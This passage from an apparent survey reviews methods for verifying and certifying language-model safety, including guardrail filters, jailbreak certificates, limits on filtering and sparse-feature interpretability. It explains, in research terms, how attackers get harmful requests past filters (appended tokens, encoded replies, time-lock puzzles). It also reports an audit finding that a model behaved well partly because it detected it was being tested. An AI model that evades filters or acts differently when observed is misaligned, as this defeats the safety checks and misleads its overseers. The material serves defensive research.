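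A larger region is harder to verify because it contains every counterexample in the smaller one and may contain more. Making a cube ten times as wide in 30 dimensions multiplies its volume by 10³⁰, but for the robot questions, this increased the number of sentences inside only from 2,821 to 55,592, or about 20 times. The larger cubes therefore contain about 5 × 10²⁸ times fewer sentences per unit of volume. The proof fails if even one point in the empty space between sentences gets the wrong label.

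Boxes around rewordings waste less space, and better tools also helped. With training adapted to the boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the medical boxes. The final experiments also used a chatbot to rephrase sentences. In these experiments, 70.6% of the altered medical sentences and 21.7% of the altered robot questions lay in boxes that a verifier had proved. These shares are close to the shares of boxes proved (73.5% and 21.9%), probably because Casadio and colleagues drew the boxes around much the same sentences that they counted. The shares of sentences are weaker evidence about sentences that nobody has generated.

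The second part of the gap looked less serious. At most three of 3,400 verified regions contained an altered sentence from the wrong class, such as "You a chump", and none of the medical regions did. But the test could only find the kinds of sentences that Casadio and colleagues generated, and the labels on those sentences weren't always reliable. Two human judges checked a sample of sentences from the robot dataset that a chatbot had rephrased, and found that only 78% and 70% clearly kept their original label. For instance, the chatbot reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?"

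These proofs guarantee less about text than the synonym certificates do. A synonym box contains every sentence on a list of perhaps 10³¹, too many to test. The only sentences known to be in a box around seven rewordings are those seven, which could be checked by running the classifier seven times. The proof adds something only if other sentences also fall in the box. Checking whether a particular sentence does requires computing its embedding, which the small network can then classify directly.

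The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the embeddings, which has at least 22 million parameters. Casadio and colleagues see this as a practical compromise, because verifiers can't keep up with the growth of language models. They propose a small verified filter in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed answers. In 2024, their method supplied the first text problems for VNN-COMP.

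### Boxes around toxic texts

Companies put filters called *guardrail classifiers* around chat models to detect harmful requests and replies. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three such filters that detect toxic language. They trained the filters themselves, starting from BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the results don't directly apply to any commercial product.

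Each filter runs the text through a transformer, takes the list of activations x at one token that summarises the text, and computes a toxicity score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid, which always increases with its input. The filter flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues collected the activations for 10,000 harmful texts, drew a rotated box around them and asked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

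Each activation contributes separately to the sum, so the score is lowest when every activation with a positive weight is at its minimum and every activation with a negative weight is at its maximum. A single evaluation at that corner answers the question exactly, without a search, even for a model with eight billion parameters.

The answer was no for all three filters. Kezins and colleagues also tried grouping the texts into clusters, with a smaller box around each, and using a more cautious threshold, but every configuration still contained a violation.

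A violation of this kind might not correspond to any text. Suppose the filter computes the score σ(2x₁ − x₂) from two activations, and the only harmful texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both score σ(2), or 0.88. The box around them also includes (1, 4), which scores σ(−2), or 0.12. The filter catches both texts, but the check reports a violation at a point that might not match any text. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert such points back into text.

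There is better evidence that the filters fail, because some of the 10,000 texts scored far below the threshold, including a list of sexist statements. The single box contains all 10,000 texts by construction, so it was certain in advance to contain a real violation, but running the filter on the texts is enough to find it. The inference is less secure for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave outlying texts out of every box.

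### Coverage of 55%, 90% and 80%

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution. They fitted one or more bell-shaped clouds (multidimensional normal distributions) to the activations of the harmful texts. The sum inside the sigmoid then follows a normal distribution for each cloud, so a short formula gives the probability that a point drawn from the clouds scores above the threshold. They call this probability the certified coverage. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the results were:

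| Filter | Threshold | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful texts | Coverage | Harmful test texts caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 55% | 86 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 90% | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 100 |

The last two columns don't agree. If only 80% of harmful texts scored above Llama's threshold, the chance that all 100 test texts would do so is about 2 in 10 billion. Either the test texts differ from the 10,000, or the fitted clouds don't match the real activations. For Llama, the clouds ignore all correlations between activations, which Kezins and colleagues list as a limitation. The coverage is therefore a property of the fitted clouds, and unlike a randomized smoothing certificate, it has no stated confidence level.

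With the more cautious threshold of 0.13, BERT's coverage rises to 100%, but the filter still misses at least one harmful text that was used to fit the distribution, which scores 0.070. False alarms on 100 harmless test texts also rise from 6 to 59.

Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's jump from 55% to 100% as a sign of volatile safety guarantees. A simpler reading is that most of the modelled scores lie close to the first threshold, 0.48. BERT's distribution is a single cloud, and the two percentages imply that the sum inside the sigmoid has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of at most about 0.75. The 0.48 threshold corresponds to a sum of −0.08, almost exactly in the middle of the sum's distribution, and the 0.13 threshold corresponds to −1.9, below nearly all of it.

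### The transformer beneath the last layer

Even if a box had passed the check, the proof would cover only the filter's last layer. The check skips the transformer, which determines whether a new toxic text produces activations inside the box. Kezins and colleagues tested this by drawing boxes around the activations of 9,900 harmful texts and counting how many of another 100 fell inside. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-back texts, but Llama's contained only 23%.

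They attribute the low figure to the way Llama spreads harmful content across its activations, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new value has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. The standard GPT-2 has 768 activations per token, so if they varied independently, a new text would be inside all 768 ranges 86% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, which reduces this to 44%. Collecting more texts would widen the box but also add more empty corners where the check can fail.

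A box can also be too large. GPT-2's contained dozens of the 100 harmless test texts, so a filter that passed the check on that box would have to flag those texts as toxic. The box also represents only the kind of harm in its 10,000 examples. Kezins and colleagues point out that there would be no guarantee for requests about weapons or self-harm, because the examples included none.

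## Chat models and guarantees over arbitrary prompts

A guardrail filter only has to sort texts into two classes, but a chat model has to write a reply to any prompt. In its specification, X is the set of all prompts and P is a property such as "the reply is not harmful" or "the reply is true", which nobody has defined formally. Researchers therefore choose an *oracle*, a program that labels each reply acceptable or unacceptable. It can be a word list, a trained classifier or another chat model. A guarantee about harm then holds only relative to the oracle, so it can be wrong where the oracle mislabels replies.

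With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and current models accept far longer ones. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only send prompts and read the outputs may need a number of queries proportional to the size of the input space X. A model could behave well on every prompt except one, and a tester who hasn't tried that prompt can't tell the model from one that always behaves well.

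This bound doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, as the cubic proof did for the networks that pick the largest number.

### Extracting an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a text one token at a time, combining fixed weights at each step, and outputs a number. Well-established algorithms can compare automata and check their properties. The automaton would be a surrogate for the language model, much as the image generator was a surrogate for TaxiNet's camera.

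To extract the automaton, the algorithm fills in a table. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible ending, and each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. Suppose the only tokens are *a* and *b*, and the model outputs 1 if the number of *a*'s is even and 0 if it is odd. Beginnings with an even number of *a*'s all share one row pattern, and beginnings with an odd number all share another. The table therefore has only two different rows, however large it is, and an automaton with two states is enough. A real model's rows would be less regular, so the algorithm finds the r patterns that best reproduce the table and builds an automaton with r states from them.

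With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, the table has about 10²⁰ cells. The error bound covers only the 10¹⁰ texts of up to two tokens, all of which are already in the table. Checking each of these texts directly would take far less computation.

The automaton could still be worth building if it stayed accurate on longer texts, but attention makes this difficult. A head that gives every token equal weight can compute the fraction of *a*'s in a text. The table's cell for p copies of *a* followed by s copies of *b* then contains p/(p + s). The number of patterns needed to reproduce these cells exactly keeps growing with the table, so no finite automaton can match even this simple head at every length.

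The construction also covers only one-layer transformers. Agarwal and colleagues did not use it to verify any language model, and they acknowledge that its exponential complexity kept them from trying it on real transformers.

### What a complete verifier could decide

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study what an algorithm with full access to a transformer's weights could determine. They consider a transformer that accepts or rejects texts and ask whether it accepts at least one text. If the transformer accepts exactly the texts that violate some property, this is the same as asking whether a counterexample to that property exists.

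| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Texts of any length, unlimited precision | undecidable: no algorithm always gives the right answer |
| Texts of at most n tokens | NP-complete if run time is measured against n, NEXPTIME-complete if measured against the number of digits in n |
| Texts of any length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The undecidability proof uses a simplified form of attention that includes only the highest-scoring tokens. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Sälzer and colleagues have since extended the proof to two-layer transformers with the usual softmax. The same paper shows that even with a length limit and only two attention layers of one head each, proving that a particular output never occurs is co-NP-complete,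 which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

These transformers classify a text in one pass, whereas a chat model feeds its own output back in as input. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, so no general algorithm can predict what it will eventually write. A different architecture may not help, because *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for state space models, the main alternative to transformers.

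Deployed models have a maximum prompt length and a fixed number of bits, so undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. NP-completeness doesn't rule out verification in practice either, since robustness for ReLU networks is also NP-complete and α,β-CROWN settles thousands of such problems. Sälzer and colleagues note that their results don't exclude incomplete methods, which are allowed to return "unknown". For chat models, the more immediate obstacles are that bounds become useless after a few layers and that nobody can write down P.

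### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

A *statistical certificate* bounds the probability of failure on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution, instead of covering every prompt. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%. The calculation does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

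Showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts takes about three million prompts without a failure. A rate of 0.3% may also be too high for a popular product, because it allows 3,000 failures in a million conversations. Most importantly, the limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, so it doesn't protect against a user who keeps changing the prompt until the model fails.

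Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has developed several certificates of this kind. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining prompt distributions. A program describes scenarios as a graph of concepts, picks parts of the graph at random and inserts them into sentence templates or images. In one example, the program generates driving scenarios that vary in features such as the weather and the direction of a turn. The image-reading model Qwen-VL responded safely to right turns in the rain with a probability of at most 10%. This gives the prompts something like a factored state space, but only for the scenarios the program can generate.

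Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certified whole conversations. They started from harmful requests in an existing benchmark and generated 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They then defined several ways of drawing a sequence of questions at random. For each request and each distribution, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were catastrophic. The table shows the median 95% interval for the rate of catastrophic conversations, across 40 requests about cybercrime:

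| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak prefix | Related questions that end close to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

(A *jailbreak* is text intended to make a model ignore its restrictions. Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, supported the research.) The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the differences between the columns are still informative. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 rises sharply from the first distribution to the second, while the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large fall. A certificate for one distribution can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when both use the same questions. The samples are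 too small to certify a low risk, because even 50 conversations without a failure leave an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate.

Combining certificates for single replies doesn't avoid this problem. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the simple lower bound on the probability that all 50 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes tightening such bounds by grouping similar stages of a conversation and modelling how the safety margin changes from turn to turn.

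### Certificates against added text

A defender can also start from a harmful prompt and cover every version that an attacker can produce with limited edits. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Its method, *erase-and-check*, runs the filter on the full prompt and on shortened copies, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

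Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end of a request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on copies with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them must be the original request, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check rejects every extended version. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. The guarantee covers all of them, and checking each prompt takes at most 21 runs of the filter.

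The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including up to 20 added ones, the number of copies to check is:

| Position of the added tokens | Growth with length n and limit d | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | more than 5 × 10²⁰ |

With a small classifier based on DistilBERT as the filter, checking a prompt for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds on average. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six.

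The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. A filter based on the chat model Llama 2 scored 92%, and one based on DistilBERT scored 100% on 120 test requests. A filter that flags everything would also score 100%, so Kumar and colleagues also measured false alarms. With the limit set to 20 tokens at the end, erase-and-check accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

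Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. If the filter flags "Write a threatening letter", then erase-and-check must also reject "Write a threatening letter for the villain in my play", because it treats the last six words as a possible attack. The guarantee assumes that added text never makes a harmful request harmless. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, since erasing words can't recover the original wording.

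Other methods run the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, as in randomized smoothing. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random tokens and abstains when the results are too evenly split. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies random changes to characters, but its certificate assumes that changing at least k characters of the attacker's text disables the attack with a stated probability. A new type of attack could violate that assumption.

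### Bounding the replies to one prompt

Chat models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so even a single prompt has an enormous number of possible replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), also from Singh's group, computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the reply to a given prompt satisfies an oracle.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1, BEAVER first extends the reply that starts with A.

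1. At the start, the probability of an acceptable reply could be anything from 0 to 1.
2. After A, the model ends its reply with probability 0.9. The complete reply "A" therefore has probability 0.54. The oracle accepts it, so the lower bound rises to 0.54.
3. After B, the model ends its reply with probability 0.8. The complete reply "B" has probability 0.24. The oracle rejects it, so the upper bound falls to 0.76.

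The remaining 0.22 belongs to replies that BEAVER hasn't resolved. Both bounds are already valid, and further computation can only tighten them. This is branch and bound again, applied to the outputs instead of the inputs or the network's units.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They call a prompt safe if the model's reply has at least a 90% probability of being acceptable, and risky otherwise, so a "safe" prompt can still produce a toxic reply up to one time in ten. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with instructions designed to provoke violations. Of 300 prompts that tested for toxic language, BEAVER certified 142 as safe and 54 as risky for Qwen3-4B, and 1 as safe and 279 as risky for Llama 3.3 70B, leaving the rest undecided. Checking each prompt took about two minutes. With the same computing budget, a verifier that sampled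 complete replies at random found only 34 risky prompts for Llama.

These replies had at most 32 tokens, and longer ones are much harder to verify. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most likely 500-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻²³. In the toxicity test, BEAVER stopped extending replies once their probability fell below 0.001, which in this example would happen after 66 tokens. It would never reach the end of a 500-token reply, so it could not certify any prompt as safe.

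Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the same tree to search only for harmful replies. They steer the search with a direction computed as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless replies. The search may miss harmful replies if the direction is poorly chosen, but the bound stays sound because it adds up the model's true probabilities for the harmful replies it finds. An uncertain finding about the model's internals can therefore help produce a proof, although the proof can only show that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe.

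### Guaranteeing the form of the output

*Constrained decoding* gives a guarantee that holds for all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Before the model chooses each token, a separate program removes the tokens that would break a set of formal rules. If the rules allow only the commands "open valve 1" to "open valve 9" and "do nothing", the system can't output anything else. The proof concerns only the separate program, so it doesn't require analysing the model.

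The rules can also restrict values, for example by preventing a system that recommends a drug from outputting a dose above 10 milligrams. But the system could still recommend 5 milligrams for a patient who is allergic to the drug, because the rules check only the form of the answer, not whether it suits the patient. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone runs the model without the separate program, as anyone can when the weights are public.

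### Limits on filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably block outputs according to their meaning. Their first argument is that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

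Their second argument also covers outputs of limited length. A user can ask the model to encode its reply, and an encoded harmful reply is still harmful if the user can decode it. If the filter can't determine which code the user has, any output could be an encoded harmful reply, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

This proof allows arbitrary codes, so it covers more than the practical threat. A code might turn "good morning" into a dangerous recipe, but only if the user's decoding table already contains the recipe, in which case the user learns nothing from the model. The realistic threat is simple codes that a user can describe in the prompt. Filters can look for some of these, but not all. Glukhov and colleagues also note that a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter that checks one conversation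 at a time can't detect this, even if it recognises every harmful text.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that some models have no effective prompt filter. The main proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and uses the puzzle's digits to choose between equally plausible wordings of an innocent prompt. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

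The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter is much weaker than the model. It also uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived. A second theorem covers filters that check outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model, but its proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. The theorems therefore rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they don't show how well a filter works for any particular model.

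Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. They also note that a system restricted to pre-approved outputs can't return anything unexpected. Specialised chatbots can be somewhat less restrictive than this. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that bounds the probability of an off-topic reply, even when the prompt is an attack.

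Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Their main proof doesn't apply to a monitor with such access, because a model must decode a hidden request before following it. The decoded request is then somewhere in the model's activations, where a monitor could find it if researchers knew how to read those activations.

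## Sparse features in large language models

Monitoring a chat model's activations requires a way to interpret them, usually a sparse autoencoder. Claims about a large model's features typically take the form "this feature is active when the text concerns X", where X may be a bridge, a programming error or a harmful request. Another language model usually produces the label X by summarising a sample of texts that activate the feature.

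A sample of texts that activate a feature can show that the feature responds to little besides X, but not that it responds to every text about X, because texts that don't activate it never enter the sample. Those missing texts matter for safety monitoring, since an inactive "harmful request" feature is reassuring only if a harmful request would have activated it. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour through a feature also needs evidence that the output depends on that feature.

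Ordinary text, unlike Othello, has no known list of true variables behind it. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether a text concerns a given concept, and can do so only for a sample of texts.

### From dictionaries to attribution graphs

In May 2024, Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. When the researchers set that feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature could influence the output, at least at a strength that never occurs naturally.

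A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how the model gets from a prompt to a reply. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic first identify features and then describe how they interact, in diagrams called *attribution graphs*. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called the *MLP*, which processes each token separately. The graphs are built on *transcoders*, sparse networks that learn to reproduce the output of an MLP from its input h:

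TC(h) = W_d ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ) + b_d ≈ MLP(h)

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder can stand in for a step of the computation. To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

1. run the model and record its attention weights and the output of every MLP
2. replace the MLPs with transcoders (Anthropic used a version whose features can contribute to several later layers)
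3. add an *error term* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's
4. hold the attention weights and error terms fixed, so that each feature's direct influence on a later one is its activation times a constant
5. remove the features with little influence on the output and group the rest by hand.

If an MLP outputs (3, 2) and its transcoder outputs (2.5, 2.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). With all the error terms included, the replacement gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the features, because a transcoder that always output zero would agree just as well, with the whole computation in the error terms. Each prompt also needs its own error terms, so there is no guarantee that a graph holds for a reworded version of the same question. Without error terms, Anthropic's best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same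 next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

The graphs have still led to explanations that passed further tests. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Anthropic reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so that figure isn't a success rate for ordinary conversations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

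Auditors use features mainly to decide what to test. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found that features for fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger on some behavioural tests over the course of training. Suppressing these features made the model misbehave more often in some of those tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. An auditor can act on such a finding even if the dictionary is incomplete. Finding no suspicious feature is much weaker evidence, because the dictionary may lack the relevant one. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents a "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder.

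### Texts that a feature misses

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features activate on new texts similar to texts already known to activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. They did not give the model a label for the feature, so a badly worded label could not cause a failure.

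Most features in a dictionary of about a million from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, did well. But of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. To check that the new texts fitted, human judges compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for real texts that did activate the feature.

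Only 6% of the well-labelled features missed half or more of the new texts, but the study covered the easier part of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, excluding those that were too rare or that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that features in larger dictionaries responded less reliably on average, so adding features may not solve the problem.

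*Feature absorption* is one known cause of gaps in a feature's coverage. If a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", activating only "algebra" on an algebra text incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating both. The "mathematics" feature then systematically fails to activate on algebra texts, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't reveal this gap. A monitor that uses a general feature for dangerous chemistry could similarly miss a particular chemical that has its own feature.

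### Different dictionaries for the same model

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, about 30% recurred in the other runs. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding concept.

Features also have no obvious correct size. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that larger dictionaries contain some information missing from smaller ones, but also divide existing features into finer ones. They then trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary's feature directions, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts related to science, Germany and fame. They therefore argue that features are not *canonical units*, meaning a unique and complete set of basic parts. Ordinary text has no agreed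 unit comparable to the square in the Othello experiments, which was a natural unit because the game's rules refer to squares.

A good label doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. A transformer with random weights still carries information about its input tokens, so its features can respond consistently to a type of text.

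### Active features and causal effects

Researchers often select a feature because its activity correlates with some behaviour, then change the feature to alter that behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observational data alone do not generally determine the effect of such a change.

Suppose a model has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero on every prompt in the sample. An output of x₁ and an output of x₁ + 5x₂ have the same value on every prompt, so the sample doesn't determine which one the model computes. But increasing x₂ by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. An intervention can change activations in a direction in which they never varied across the prompts, so those prompts may not determine even the sign of the effect.

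With access to the weights, researchers can calculate the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. For a small change Δ, the effect is approximately

Δ · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output at the current activations. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes on four combinations of model and autoencoder. Where deleting a single feature had a measurable effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probes in 17–35%. The probes probably did worse than coin tosses because they read only the last token and predict no change when a feature is active only on earlier ones.

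Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a standard importance score ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect that they found in the larger comparison.

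Even features for single words, which are among the easiest to check, often have small effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features in several models. In 178 of 208 layer tests, this significantly lowered the model's score for the word on average. But deleting a feature for an ordinary noun changed the score by more than 0.1 (about 10% in the word's odds) in only 13% of cases, compared with 58% for numbers. The effect also depended on the family of dictionaries. With the LlamaScope family, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its previous rank in 96–98% of cases.

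A feature can also seem to match a concept's direction but never respond to the concept. Suppose a model represents "cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "car" by (−1, 0). A dictionary with only the second direction may appear to contain both, because many matching scores ignore the sign, but its feature will be inactive on every text about cats. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this in a small artificial model with known features. Of 22 features that a well-trained autoencoder appeared to have recovered, two had no effect when deleted. For a badly trained autoencoder, the number was 17. In GPT-2, Bal found only seven good matches for 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert, so it is still unclear how common the problem is in large language models.

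### Features compared with labelled probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder would help detect harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe trained on labelled examples was nearly perfect, even on jailbreak prompts unlike its training data. Classifiers that used a small number of sparse features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

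This result matters for monitoring, where people know what they want to detect and can collect examples of it. It matters less for audits, where auditors may not know in advance which behaviour to look for. For instance, a probe for harmful requests can't reveal that a model recognises tests, so someone would have to think of training a separate probe for that.

### Reading neurons directly

A *neuron* in a language model is one hidden unit of an MLP. It multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the token's running activations. Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over many neurons. Several studies in 2026 argue that neurons are easier to interpret than this account suggests.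 For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits made of neurons.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes the strongest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most cases where a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things to the neuron gradually coming to detect related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

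These figures depend on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one counts, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more specific measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs only some of its MLP sections, called experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random texts.

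Random texts are an easy comparison because most are unrelated to the description. Accuracy can also mislead when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictor is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. It will then flag about 50 passages wrongly for every one it flags correctly.

The number of neurons used per token also matters for explaining a whole computation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold. An explanation of each token therefore has more parts in the larger models, even though they are sparser in relative terms.

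In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. They used the *J-lens*, a method for reading out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce "John" for two prompts that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron didn't mention John.

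Neurons can still respond to many kinds of text, because this result concerns their contribution on each occasion. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the result also doesn't mean that one neuron holds one fact.

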